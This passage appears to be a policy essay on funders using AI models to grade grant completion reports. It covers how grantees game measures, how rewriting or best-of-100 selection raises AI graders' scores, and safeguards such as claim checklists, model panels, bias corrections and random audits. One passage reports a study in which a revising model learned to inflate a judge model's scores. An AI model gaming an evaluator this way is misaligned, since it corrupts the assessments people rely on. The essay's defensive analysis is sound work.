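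The small model needs two changes to show this. Staff who care about the trainees would do some real work with no grade at all, so let each unit of $q$ be worth 1 to them regardless. And because the two kinds of effort use the same hours, let the cost include an extra $0.25\,q\,s$, so that more of one makes the other more expensive. The grantee's best choices are then:

| Value of a grade point ($w$) | Real results, $k = 0.25$ | Real results, $k = 0.1$ | Grade, $k = 0.1$ |
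|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 1.33 | 4.67 |
| 3 | 3.33 | 0.67 | 7.33 |

Up to $w = 1$, presentation isn't worth the staff time, and the incentive works as the funder hoped. Beyond that point, the effect of higher stakes depends on $k$. They still improve real results if presentation takes a fair amount of staff time, but they make real results worse if it takes little. In that second case, at $w = 3$ the program achieves less than it would have with no grade, even though its grade is higher than at any smaller $w$.

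If $c$ is the strength of the competition for staff time, here 0.25, then once the grantee is putting effort into presentation, higher stakes reduce real results whenever

$$c\,b > k\,a$$

With these numbers the left side is 0.125, which is less than 0.25 but more than 0.1. So a fall in the cost of presentation can make a working incentive backfire.

The numbers are invented, and there is a good argument that AI tools would reduce the harm. If a chatbot can write the whole report in an afternoon, presentation takes almost no staff time, so $c$ falls towards zero and we return to the harmless version of the model. This depends largely on whether grantees stop after that afternoon or keep working on the report because other grantees are doing the same.

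Holmstrom and Milgrom also imagine a homeowner who can measure whether a builder finishes on time, but not whether the builder is careful or gives good advice. The best contract in their model is a fixed price with no bonus for punctuality, even if the builder doesn't mind financial risk. This result assumes that the job is worthless if the builder neglects the part nobody can measure. Few grants are quite like that, but the closer a program comes, the weaker the case for tying money to its grade.

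### How job-training centres timed their reports

For many years, the US government ran a program much like the job-training grant. Under a 1982 law, more than 620 local centres trained disadvantaged people for work, and they were largely free to choose whom to admit and how to teach them. Centres that beat their targets got modest budget increases. The most important target was the share of trainees who had a job on the day the centre officially closed their case.

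The centres could partly choose when to close a person's case. Courty and Marschke (2003), in *Making Government Accountable*, explain that under an earlier program some people had stayed enrolled for two or three years after their last contact with it. This kept failures out of the statistics. The US Department of Labor therefore told centres to close any case after 90 days without training.

On average, the centres closed a case at once if the person had a job when training ended. Otherwise, they closed it as soon as the person started a job, or on the last of the 90 days if the person hadn't found one. Their employment rates would have been about 20% lower if they had been required to report on the day training ended. A centre that reported 65%, for example, would have reported about 52%.

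Waiting isn't gaming if the centre spends the time helping someone find work. To tell the difference, Courty and Marschke looked at what centres did at the end of the financial year, when the count started again from zero. Suppose a centre has a target of 64%. It has closed 1,000 cases, 650 of them for people in work, and has 100 unemployed people still on its books. Closing those cases now would lower its rate from 65% to 59% and lose the award, so it holds them until the next year. A centre with 750 people in work could close all 100 cases and still report 68%. One with 500 in work has already missed the target. Both do best to close the 100 cases now and start the next year without them.

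The centres did tend to close cases sooner when they were doing very well or very badly. It's hard to see how that could benefit the trainees.

The centres that most often timed case closures to improve their scores had the smallest gains in earnings per person. Courty and Marschke think tracking the best moment to close each case took resources away from training. Badly run centres might instead be more inclined to game the scores, but *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (Courty and Marschke, 2004), the published version of the research, concludes that the practice harmed the program's true goal.

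In 1990 the department switched to measuring employment and earnings over the three months after a case closed. This made timing less useful, but the centres found other ways to respond. In a survey by Courty and Marschke, nine of eleven administrators said case managers had started monitoring people until the three months were up. Some centres paid for childcare, transport or clothing during that period, and case managers pressed employers to keep people on until the third month. All the administrators said they stopped offering help after that. Some of this may have helped trainees, but it also moved the deadline staff were working towards by three months.

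Evidence on choosing easier clients is more reassuring. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, in *The Performance of Performance Standards*, find that this practice had little effect on the same program's efficiency. They are more worried about the measures, which were only weakly, and sometimes perversely, related to long-term impact. Courty, Kim and Marschke, in *Curbing Creamskimming*, find that when the rules made a group more valuable to caseworkers, they enrolled more people from it. Such rules reduce the temptation to avoid a whole group, but caseworkers can still pick the most promising people within it.

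In *A General Test of Gaming*, Courty and Marschke propose comparing the correlation between a measure and the true goal before and after the measure starts to count. If the correlation falls, people are probably gaming the measure. Courty and Marschke found evidence of gaming in a public organisation. An AI grader that tracks real results well in a funder's trial on old reports, which grantees wrote for human readers, could therefore do worse once grantees know about it.

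### Meeting hospital targets at patients' expense

In 2001 the English health service began giving each hospital and ambulance organisation a public rating of up to three stars, based on about 50 kinds of targets. Managers of poorly rated organisations risked losing their jobs. Reported performance improved sharply. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by spring 2004. Auditors found that patients were also more satisfied, so some of the improvement was real.

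*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes how ambulance services and hospitals responded to performance targets. Ambulances had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. An inquiry found that a third of ambulance organisations had "corrected" response times to bring them under the limit, and graphs of their response times had a suspicious spike at eight minutes. Some hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations during the period when inspectors measured waiting times. Others left patients in ambulances outside until the hospital was sure of seeing them within four hours. One target required hospitals to move emergency patients from trolleys to beds within 12 hours, and some met it by putting the trolleys in hallways and calling them beds.

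In the most harmful case Bevan and Hood report, a hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Over two years, 25 patients lost their sight as a result, and the true number is probably higher. No figure was false, so a grader that compared the hospital's figures with the target would have correctly concluded that the hospital had met it.

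In 2004–05, the hospitals' own official figures showed that 96% of emergency patients waited no longer than the four-hour limit, but only 77% of patients in an independent survey said they had. Patients may misremember how long they waited, but probably not by enough to explain the 19-point gap.

Most organisations probably didn't manipulate their figures. In the studies that Bevan and Hood cite, between 7% and 33% were gaming in some way, and an audit of 41 hospital organisations found deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at three. The only evidence that surgeons avoided risky patients to protect their published death rates is anecdotal. Bevan and Hood worry more about the honest majority, because managers who report their failures see others get better ratings by hiding them, and some will decide that honesty isn't worth it. The share of grantees who game an AI grader in its first year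 could therefore be a poor guide to the share in its fifth.

### Nonsense essays with top marks

Software has graded exam essays for decades, which gives early evidence of how people respond when a machine reads their work. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organisation, developed a grader called e-rater, which used measurable features as stand-ins for good writing, such as long and uncommon words and the number and length of paragraphs. *Stumping E-Rater*, a 2001 paper by Powers, Burstein and colleagues at ETS, describes ways the software might grade inaccurately if it were the only grader in an important exam.

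Les Perelman, a writing researcher at MIT, and three undergraduates later spent four weeks building a program that turned one to three keywords into an essay of gibberish. In *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, Perelman (2020) reports submitting 38 of these essays to a practice site for the GRE, a test for admission to graduate school. Sixteen got the top score of 6, and 14 of those were between 950 and 999 words long, just under the 1,000-word limit.

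ETS then built a detector for the program's essays. Perelman objects that no student could have used the program in an exam room anyway. But students can memorise rare words and pad their paragraphs, and the detector wouldn't stop that. The essays it flagged still got moderate to high scores. The detector's designers, Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), expect that developers won't think of everything and will partly rely on outsiders to find weaknesses.

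A current language model is unlikely to give top marks to gibberish, so the way test-takers responded is more relevant. Perelman cites ETS research in which e-rater scored essays from mainland China, on average, more than half a point higher than people did. The ETS researchers suggested that one reason might be coaching schools, which have students memorise long, grammatical passages they can use for almost any question. A human reader may notice that such a passage is slightly off the subject. A grant consultant could sell the equivalent, such as three well-written pages on sustainability that fit any program.

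### Writing for AI reviewers

Researchers who submit papers already have reason to expect an AI reader. AAAI, a major AI conference, tried AI-generated reviews in its official process for 2026. Some funders also use AI on applications, which is indirect evidence about grading results. Thelwall and colleagues report that the Spanish foundation "la Caixa" uses a language model to identify applications that are unlikely to succeed, and that people quickly check these before the foundation rejects them. They warn that applicants may start writing for AI instead of for experts.

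Several experiments from 2026 suggest that grantees could raise their grades by rewriting their reports for an AI grader. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) took 60 random papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and had AI models rewrite them without any examples of what had worked before. Every AI reviewer tested raised more scores than it lowered after the rewrites. The researchers also checked which words had changed, to make sure the papers hadn't just become better. GPT-5.4 raised a larger share of the scores than the older GPT-5.1 did, so progress in AI may help the people writing for a grader as much as it helps the grader.

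The rewriting also made the papers more alike, raising the average text similarity between pairs from 0.497 to 0.529. The change is small, but if hundreds of grantees use the same few chatbots, their reports will be harder for a grader to tell apart.

*Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026) likewise reports that superficial rewording can change an AI reviewer's verdict. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* finds that AI reviewers reward better presentation over better science, and warns that authors will respond by repackaging their research instead of improving it. The same shift occurs in the small model when $k$ falls and the two kinds of effort compete for time.

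People don't always agree with the AI reviewers' preferences. *LLM-REVal* picked the 15 pairs of papers in which AI reviewers most favoured an AI-written paper over a human-written one on a similar topic. Two people judged each pair. They chose the human-written paper 57% of the time and the AI-written one 33% of the time. There is no sign here that people shared the AI reviewers' preference, though with only 30 judgements the difference could be due to chance. The pairs with the widest gaps are also the ones where the AI reviewers were most likely to be wrong.

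These are all experiments, so they show that writing for the grader can work but not how many authors do it. There is even less evidence about completion reports, because few funders have used an AI grader long enough for grantees to adapt.

### Practising on a copy of the grader

The job-training centres took years of running programs to learn how to beat their targets. A grantee facing an AI grader might learn in an afternoon, because it can run a copy of the grader and revise its report until the score goes up.

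A grantee can copy the AI grader exactly if the funder publishes its model and instructions, and may still be able to build a rough copy if it doesn't. The best model in the study of UK grant applications was Gemma 3, which anyone can download, and Thelwall and colleagues took its instructions from the assessment criteria on the funder's public website. An applicant could probably have built something very similar.

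A grantee that can practice on the grader could raise its score by having a chatbot write many versions of its report, all with the same facts, and submitting the one that scores highest. If the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3 points on the six-point scale, the best of 20 versions will score about 0.56 points above the average version, and the best of 100 about 0.75 points above it. If the funder rounds to whole grades, an extra 0.75 points would move about three-quarters of reports up a grade. At 40 cents a reading and five readings per version, scoring 100 versions of a long report would cost about $200, plus the cost of writing them.

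The funder can't remove this advantage by running its grader more times, because the wording the grantee selected really does score higher with that model.

It is uncertain how much a grantee would gain by trying many versions of a completion report and keeping the one that scores highest. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), one language model repeatedly revised essays while another scored them. The judge's scores for the original essays were close to people's scores, but its scores for the revised essays were much higher than people's. This gap was larger when the writer and the judge could see the same earlier conversation. It was smaller with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5, which suggests that better models may be harder to fool in this way. The experiment used essays, so it can't show how large a grantee's gain would be.

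Practicing on a copy of the grader isn't always gaming, either. *APRES* (2026) describes a tool that revises a research paper to raise its predicted impact, and presents it as a way for authors to explain their work more clearly. A grantee might get a low score on its draft because the report doesn't account for 200 dropouts, and then find out what happened to them, which is what the funder would want. A useful test is whether the revisions add evidence or only change the wording.

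### One flaw in every grade

Human graders also have weaknesses, but not all the same ones. If 30 people grade 300 reports, a trick that works on only one grader affects about ten reports, and the grantee usually doesn't know who will read its report. If a single AI grades them all, a trick that works on it could affect all 300.

This changes who has reason to look for tricks. Suppose it costs $20,000 to find a reliable way of raising the grade, and a better grade on one report is worth $2,000. A grantee with only one report would not pay for the search, but a consultant could sell the method to 300 such grantees for up to $600,000 in total. Large organisations that submit dozens of reports a year might also find the search worthwhile, which would give them another advantage over small ones.

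A shared flaw is also easier to fix, since the funder can correct it for every grantee at once. But the funder has to find the flaw first, and neither the consultant nor the consultant's clients have any reason to mention it. The most visible symptom would be higher grades. If the average grade rose from 3.9 to 4.4 in a year, the funder couldn't tell from the grades alone whether its programs had improved or its grantees had learned what to write.

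## Safeguards inside the grading process

If an AI grader gives higher grades to reports with neat headings and confident prose, a funder can change what the grader reads, which questions it answers, or how its answers are turned into a grade. These changes take little work because nobody has to visit the program or look anything up, but that also means they can't catch a false figure that is consistent with the rest of the report.

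### Forms and length limits

The simplest safeguard is to ask for less writing. The job-training grantee could fill in a form with how many people enrolled, how many finished, how many were in work six months later, and how it found out. Boxes for numbers leave no room for flattering descriptions of the results. A standard layout also removes the formatting differences that swayed four of Soumik's five models more than length did.

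A length limit alone is a weaker safeguard. The impact case studies in Britain's research assessment were five pages long, and ChatGPT 4o-mini still gave nearly all of them the top mark. Writers also treat a limit as a target. Most of the nonsense essays that got full marks from e-rater stopped just short of the 1,000-word limit.

A form has no box for events nobody expected, such as the closure of the town's largest employer, so it needs a short space for comments. Grantees will write those comments as persuasively as they can. They will also interpret every box in the way that favors them most, so before the course starts, the funder has to define "in work" and set the date of the count.

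### Extracting the claims before grading

A funder that still gets long reports can have one model turn each report into a list of checkable claims with page numbers. A second model then grades only the list, so it doesn't receive the participants' stories or the report's confident tone.

What the first model looks for matters a great deal. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, had models decide whether each of 400 answers fully matched a reference text. Half the answers were exact copies of the reference, and the rest covered only half of its material. The models used one of three methods: checking each claim in the answer against the reference, judging the whole answer with a rubric, or listing what the reference contained and checking that the answer covered it. The table shows the share of answers they labelled correctly.

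| Model | Check the answer's own claims | Judge the whole answer | Check for what should be there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 85% | 98% |
| GPT-4.1 | 57% | 72% | 93% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 55% | 70% | 87% |

GPT-4.1 recognised only 16% of the incomplete answers when it checked the claims each answer made, compared with 87% when it checked for what a complete answer should contain. Checking the claims did worst because an incomplete answer can be true in every detail.

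The test somewhat favors the winning method, because Zhang made the incomplete answers by leaving out half the reference. In another set, where the bad answers contained common misconceptions, checking the answer's own claims worked at least as well as the rubric. A funder worried about both gaps and false statements should probably run the two checks separately, because a single prompt that combined them caught fewer gaps than the coverage check alone.

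For the job-training grant, the reference is the grant agreement, which sets a goal for everyone who enrolled. Suppose the completion report gives the 500 enrolments in one chapter and the 300 finishers in another. A list of the report's own claims would contain "500 people enrolled" and "66% of finishers were in work", and both are true. A list based on the agreement looks different:

| What the agreement requires | What the report contains | Result |
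|---|---|---|
| Number enrolled | 500 | Given |
| Work status of all 500 after six months | Status of the 300 finishers | 200 people missing |
| Number of the 500 in work | 198, all of them finishers | Incomplete |

This safeguard reveals the 200 missing people but not whether they found work. Only payroll records show that 32 of them did. The right verdict is therefore "not shown", with a question to the grantee.

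The grantee might answer that, according to its case managers, 110 of the 200 have jobs. That would bring the total to 308 and meet the goal. In a list of claims, the 110 looks as reliable as a payroll figure because the first model has removed the vague wording that might have made a reader suspicious. The list therefore needs a column for the source of each number. Even so, the funder benefits, because a grantee that could previously stay silent about 200 people now has to make a specific claim that someone can check against outside records.

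The first model can also make mistakes, especially with claims about causes. The Stockholm Environment Institute gave a model extra training to extract information for rating how well policies had worked. The model got better at extracting six kinds of information but worse at three, including outcomes and whether the policy had caused them.

### Narrow questions with required evidence

To keep the second model from giving the list a vague overall grade, a funder can ask it narrow questions, such as "Does the report give the work status of everyone who enrolled?", and require a passage from the report to support each "yes". Ordinary software can confirm that the passage is in the report. The model also needs a "can't tell" option. *Autorubric* (2026), a free toolkit for grading with criteria that are either met or unmet, includes one.

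*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar method. A model turns the rubric into a checklist once, and the system then locks it so that the grader applies the same questions to every text. The grader marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present, and cites evidence. A formula fitted to 200 human-graded examples converts the results to the human scale.

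The measure of agreement with people is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, and it penalises large disagreements most. On student essays, GPT-4o mini scored 0.46 when it simply applied the rubric. Converting those grades to the human scale raised the score to 0.54, and the full method raised it to 0.71, so the conversion accounted for about a third of the improvement. Dropping the evidence requirement from the full method lowered the score to 0.68, a difference that could be due to chance. Requiring evidence may help people check grades more than it improves the model's grading.

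RAND, an American research organisation, found that splitting up a rubric can make AI grading less accurate. Its paper *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) compared five methods on work that experts had already graded, including essays, biology answers and chatbots' responses to harmful requests. A plain rubric in a single prompt was the most reliable. On the responses to harmful requests, GPT-4.1's average error was 10% of the scale with the plain rubric and 24% when the researchers split the rubric into weighted sub-criteria. On essays, the two methods did about equally well.

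The RAND report's main result is that the plain rubric cut errors by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with baseline graders. This mostly measures the benefit of a better model, because the baselines were weaker models using the same kind of rubric. The comparison with people is more useful. The best AI grader's average error was about 3 points lower than that of three non-experts on essays, and it did about as well as non-experts on biology, for less than a thousandth of the cost.

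These results could be consistent if narrow questions help a model check facts, such as whether a report accounts for all 500 people, but hurt when they split up a judgement. If the model has to judge whether the report makes a plausible case that the course got people into work, five sub-questions may only give it five chances to get that wrong. The method also has to suit the model. Soumik combined a five-part rubric with step-by-step reasoning and ran each comparison in both orders, which raised agreement with people by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 but made no clear difference for GPT-4o.

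A grantee can adapt by writing one good sentence for every question. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), AI-written essays got full marks for a suitable style in 70 of 72 ratings. A question that nearly everyone passes does little to separate good programs from bad ones. The software that checks a quotation confirms only that the grantee wrote it.

### Rules written as code

Once the numbers are in a list, the funder doesn't need a model to compare them with the goal. Let $n$ be the number enrolled, $w$ the number known to be in work, and $u$ the number whose status is unknown. A few lines of code can apply this rule:

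$$
\text{verdict} =
\begin{cases}
\text{met} & \text{if } w/n \ge 0.6 \\
\text{missed} & \text{if } (w+u)/n < 0.6 \\
\text{not shown} & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

For the job-training report, $w/n$ is 39.6% and $(w+u)/n$ is 79.6%, so the verdict is "not shown". The code gives the same answer every time, and the grantee can read the code before signing the agreement.

Huang and colleagues went further with PAJAMA, a system that uses code to judge the writing itself. They had GPT-4o write 52 short programs that score a text on qualities such as structure, relevance and readability, then combined the results. Writing the programs cost about 5 cents. Having GPT-4o judge the same sets of 56,000 to 233,000 pairs of answers would have cost $133 to $300.

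Irrelevant changes also affected PAJAMA's programs less. When the researchers swapped the order of two answers or added irrelevant features, the programs' verdict stayed the same 64% of the time, compared with 48% for Qwen2.5-14B, a small AI grader. Answers with irrelevant features won 20% of the time under PAJAMA and 44% under Qwen.

But PAJAMA's judgements were usually less accurate. The researchers trained some small models on its verdicts and others on an AI grader's. On one dataset, the models trained on PAJAMA's verdicts were right 73% of the time and the others 83%. On reasoning questions, the figures were 46% and 74%. PAJAMA did better in two of three comparisons on one set of difficult chat questions.

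Code that counts signs of good writing would also be easy to game. Some of these scoring programs give credit for headings and for linking words such as "therefore", which a chatbot can add in seconds. That makes code a poor safeguard here, though it is a good one for comparing numbers such as 198 and 500.

Policy Atlas' *Five lessons from building evidence-strength scoring into an AI policy tool* describes a sensible way to divide scoring between a model and fixed rules, used at Nesta, a British innovation charity. In the tool's first version, a model gave each piece of research up to five stars. The ratings were inconsistent, and users couldn't tell where they came from. In the current version, the model only identifies the type of document, such as a systematic review or an expert opinion. Fixed rules turn that label into a score and lower it for cause-and-effect studies with small samples.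 The team checked the model's labels against 90 documents that people had labelled. A user who disagrees with a score can now see whether to dispute the label or the rule.

### Panels of different models

Some questions will still need a model's judgement, and a funder might hope that several models would correct one another's mistakes. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), a test of how well AI systems understand office documents, takes a majority vote of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on each yes-or-no question.

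A panel helps less than its size suggests if its members make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. If $k$ models have an average correlation of $\phi$ between their errors, they are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\phi}$$

independent votes. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 votes, and no number of similar models could be worth more than 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel.

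When all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. Kohli deliberately included many sentences that people disagree about, so a panel might do better on clearer questions. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar problem on a different task, where ten models provided only as much information as about 3.5 independent votes. Varying the model family or the style of the instructions didn't remove the shared errors.

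A panel may still be a worthwhile defence against gaming. A phrase that happens to earn a better grade from one model has less effect when two others also vote. But a panel doesn't help against tricks that work on most models, such as tidy formatting, and a grantee can practise on three models almost as easily as on one.

### A model that argues against the report

A completion report is a one-sided argument by someone who wants a good grade, and such arguments can mislead an AI grader. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), GPT-4o became much less accurate when a single adviser argued confidently for the wrong answer. A funder could therefore have a second model argue against the report before the grader assesses it. *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025), a survey of such methods, describes one that works like a court, with a critic, a defender and a grader, and reports that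 it brings AI grades closer to people's.

Newer evidence on debate is mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that, among AI judges that started without an assigned opinion, hearing both sides significantly helped only GPT-5.2 and made Claude Sonnet 4 and several open models less accurate. A plausible explanation is that debate helps most when it gives the judge new information.

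A critic that reads only the completion report might point out that 300 falls short of 500, but a good checklist does that too. The critic would be more useful if it also had the grantee's earlier progress reports, which might show 80 people leaving in the first month.

The main danger is that a critic finds more to attack in an honest report, such as one that explains why 200 people dropped out. Grantees could learn to say less, or use their own critic to prepare answers to every objection. A funder should test the critic on old reports that the funder knows are accurate and complete, and count how many lose marks.

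### Correcting for length and other measured biases

The funder can also leave the grader alone and adjust its scores. To correct for length, it needs some reports that people have graded too. It measures how much the gap between the AI grade and the human grade grows with each extra page, then calculates

$$\text{adjusted score} = \text{AI score} - \beta\,(L - L_0)$$

where $\beta$ is that extra credit per page, $L$ is the report's length and $L_0$ is a reference length. If $\beta$ is 0.01 points and $L_0$ is 30 pages, a 60-page report loses 0.3 points and a 12-page report gains 0.18.

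The human grades are essential because longer reports can be better. In simulated data from *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), length has a correlation of 0.38 with human scores and 0.56 with AI scores, and only the excess in the AI correlation is bias. In *Play Favorites* (2025), real AI scores rose with length, but the relationship almost disappeared after the researchers accounted for human scores. A correction based on AI scores alone would have lowered the scores of good reports.

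Each model also needs its own correction. Applying Llama 3.3's correction to Claude Sonnet 4 would make Claude's bias worse, because Claude slightly favoured shorter answers in Soumik's test. A simpler option is to tell the model to ignore length. *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (2025) found that this instruction mostly worked for the length of a whole interview, though the models still favoured longer individual remarks.

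A grantee that knows the formula will write less, which is mostly good, but it might leave out a 20-page annex of payroll records to avoid losing 0.2 points. A length correction can also reward brevity too much. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) adjusts scores in this way without an upper limit, so a short answer can get more than full marks.

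Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, propose a more general adjustment. They change things that shouldn't matter, such as formatting, and measure how far the scores move. They then pull all the scores towards the middle and add random noise, choosing the amounts so that

$$\Pr\left[\,\lVert M(D) - M(D') \rVert > \tau\,\right] \le \delta$$

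Here $M(D)$ is the set of adjusted scores and $M(D')$ is the set after one of these irrelevant changes. A random change of this kind will rarely shift the scores by more than a chosen amount $\tau$. With four AI graders, the adjusted scores correlated 61% to 99% with the original rankings.

The guarantee covers biases that the funder has measured, and others no larger than those. It also concerns the average irrelevant change, whereas a grantee searches for the wording that moves the score most. Feuer and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't make grades more accurate. Pulling scores together to halve the advantage of polish also halves the difference between a good program and a bad one, and the noise could decide whether a grantee near the pass mark gets paid. Measuring the biases is more useful than adjusting the scores, because a funder who knows that reformatting typically moves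 a grade by 0.3 points knows not to base a decision on a difference of 0.2.

### Should the funder publish its grader?

Each of these safeguards works differently once grantees know about it. If the funder publishes the model, the instructions and the code, a grantee can test the grader before signing and rerun it to support an appeal. But the grantee can also test drafts of its report on an exact copy of the grader. Hong and colleagues warn that a transparent, standardised grader may be easier to optimise against.

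Keeping the grading instructions secret makes rehearsal harder, but it also hides the funder's mistakes. A grantee that can't see the instructions can't tell whether they misstate its goal, and nobody outside can tell whether an official rewrote them after reading a favoured grantee's report. The instructions are also unlikely to stay equally secret from everyone. A consultant with 50 clients can work out a good deal about what earns a high grade by comparing their reports and grades, while a village association sees only its own.

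One compromise is to publish the rubric and a list of five tested models, then draw one of them by lottery after the reports arrive. Suppose that trying 100 versions of a report on a known grader gains 0.75 points, as in the earlier example. If wording's effects on two models' scores have a correlation of 0.4, a version chosen for one model gains only 0.3 points on another. A grantee that practised on one of the five models would gain about 0.39 points on average, because that model has a one-in-five chance of being drawn.

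A better-prepared grantee would test its 100 versions on all five models and submit the one with the best average. Its expected gain would be

$$0.75 \times \sqrt{\frac{1 + 4 \times 0.4}{5}} \approx 0.54$$

The lottery therefore removes about half the advantage of a grantee that practises on one model, but only a little over a quarter of the advantage of one that can pay for five times as many trial runs. Averaging the grades of all five models would leave the well-prepared grantee with the same 0.54 points, and no one's grade would depend on a draw. At a few dollars a report, averaging seems the better choice. If a funder holds a lottery, it should draw one model for the whole round, so that no grantee gets a stricter grader than its competitors.

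Another compromise is for the funder to publish the full grading setup along with the grades. To prove that the setup hasn't changed in the meantime, the funder could publish a hash of it before the deadline. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file, and it changes if anyone alters a single word. Hong and colleagues' system stores a hash of its locked checklist. Grantees couldn't rehearse on the exact grader, but they could rerun it for an appeal.

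This protects only one round. By the next, everyone has the file, so the funder has to change the grader and test it again. That makes grades harder to compare between years. Grantees also lose the chance to dispute how the grader tends to score before they sign. The funder could restore some of that chance by publishing a dozen invented reports, with the grade for each and the reasons for it.

The funder should publish the form, the list of required facts, the rubric and the code from the start. A grantee that rehearses against the question "How many of the 500 were in work?" learns to keep track of its dropouts, which is what the funder wants. The funder could hold back the choice of model and the exact instructions until it has graded the reports, because rehearsing against a model's overall impression teaches a grantee to write for that model. It should also rely on the model choice and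 instructions for as little of the grade as possible.

*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) offers a template for the public record. It has five cards with 45 questions about an AI grader's context, criteria, testing, setup and results. Some are technical, such as which version of the model the funder used and which other prompts it tried. Others are about whether grading is appropriate at all, what the criteria miss, and what harm a wrong grade could do. A funder could answer most of them before the deadline and add the prompt later.

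The cards come with no evidence that filling them in improves grading, and a careless funder could have a chatbot answer all 45 questions. They would still give a grantee something specific to challenge. They also raise a practical problem with appeals, because companies can change or withdraw their models without notice. This is another reason for a funder to use a model it can download and keep.

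## Safeguards outside the grader: independent evidence and random audits

Suppose 230 of the 500 people in the job-training grant are in work after six months, and the manager adds 100 invented jobs, with employers and start dates. The completion report now lists 330 people in work, or 66%, and every table adds up. A grantee that really got 330 people into work could have submitted the same report, so a grader that passes the honest grantee must also pass the dishonest one. A better checklist, a panel of models or an experienced human evaluator couldn't detect the invented jobs from the report alone.

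The funder needs evidence from someone other than the grantee. Payroll records are good evidence partly because an employer who puts an invented worker on the payroll normally owes tax on the wages, whereas a manager can invent a payslip for free. These records miss cash work and some self-employment, so the grant agreement should specify in advance which records will count.

The funder can also survey the people the program served or commission a field audit. In England, an independent survey of hospital patients contradicted the waiting times the hospitals reported. The US housing department's planned tool, which collects the invoices behind grantees' payments, would be a partial safeguard, because a grantee and a supplier can agree on a false invoice.

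Field audits cost far more than AI grading, so most funders can afford to audit only a sample of grants. Randomised evidence from three countries gives some idea of what auditing a sample can achieve.

### Roads in Indonesia

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) reports an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with government money. Before construction started, Olken told a randomly chosen group of villages that the government's audit agency would definitely audit them. The other villages had the usual audit chance of about 4%.

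To measure theft, Olken's engineers dug core samples from the finished roads to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel the roads contained. Surveyors asked local suppliers about prices and workers about wages. The team also built four short test roads to learn how much material is normally lost in honest construction.

On paper, nothing was missing anywhere, because each village had to account for every rupiah it received. But the engineers couldn't find 27.7% of the reported road spending in the villages without a guaranteed audit, compared with 19.2% in the villages that expected one. The villages had reported roughly the right prices and exaggerated the quantities, which are harder to check from a desk. (The estimated reduction of 8.5 percentage points is imprecise, and other ways of analysing the data put it between about 5 and 9.)

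Most of the audits' effect seems to have come from the threat of an audit. The final audits took place after the engineers had finished measuring, and the villages that auditors had also visited during construction did no better than the rest of the audit group.

Almost a fifth of the money still went missing when an audit was guaranteed. The auditors reported problems in 90% of villages, but most were procedural, such as missing receipts, and few would have proved theft in court. Relatives of the project's head were also 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road in the audited villages. Hiring them may have been another way to take money from the project, since the auditors didn't check who had been hired.

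Olken also gave villagers anonymous comment forms. These reduced the missing money by about 5 to 9 points when schools sent them home with children, but had no measurable effect when neighbourhood heads handed them out. The forms the heads distributed came back with better scores, which suggests the heads gave them to people who liked the project. A funder that surveys trainees should therefore collect their contact details when they enrol and write to them directly, because a grantee that passes on the questionnaire can choose who gets it.

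### Lotteries in Brazil

Since 2003, Brazil's federal government has picked municipalities by public lottery and sent 10 to 15 auditors to each for a week or two. Because the lottery sometimes picks the same place again, *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) could compare previously audited municipalities with those facing their first audit in the same round. Auditors found about 8% fewer acts of corruption in the previously audited municipalities.

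This effect is smaller than the one in Indonesia, but the two figures measure different things. Both groups in Brazil had the same chance of an audit in that round, so the 8% is only the added effect of an earlier audit.

News of nearby audits also reduced corruption. In municipalities with a local AM radio station, corruption fell by another 7.5% for each neighbouring municipality that had been audited, but there was no such effect in places without local media. Audits also made a later police crackdown or conviction about 20% more likely. In the researchers' model, fear of legal consequences accounts for 72% of the fall in corruption.

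But the audits had no detectable effect on mismanagement, such as badly stored food or forms officials had filled in wrongly. A funder can therefore expect audits to discourage reports of invented jobs, but not to make a poor training course good.

### Who chooses and pays the grader

The most relevant of the three studies for AI grading is about auditors who were already supposed to be independent. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories likely to cause heavy pollution must submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. The rules looked strict. An auditor could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row and could lose its licence for a false report.

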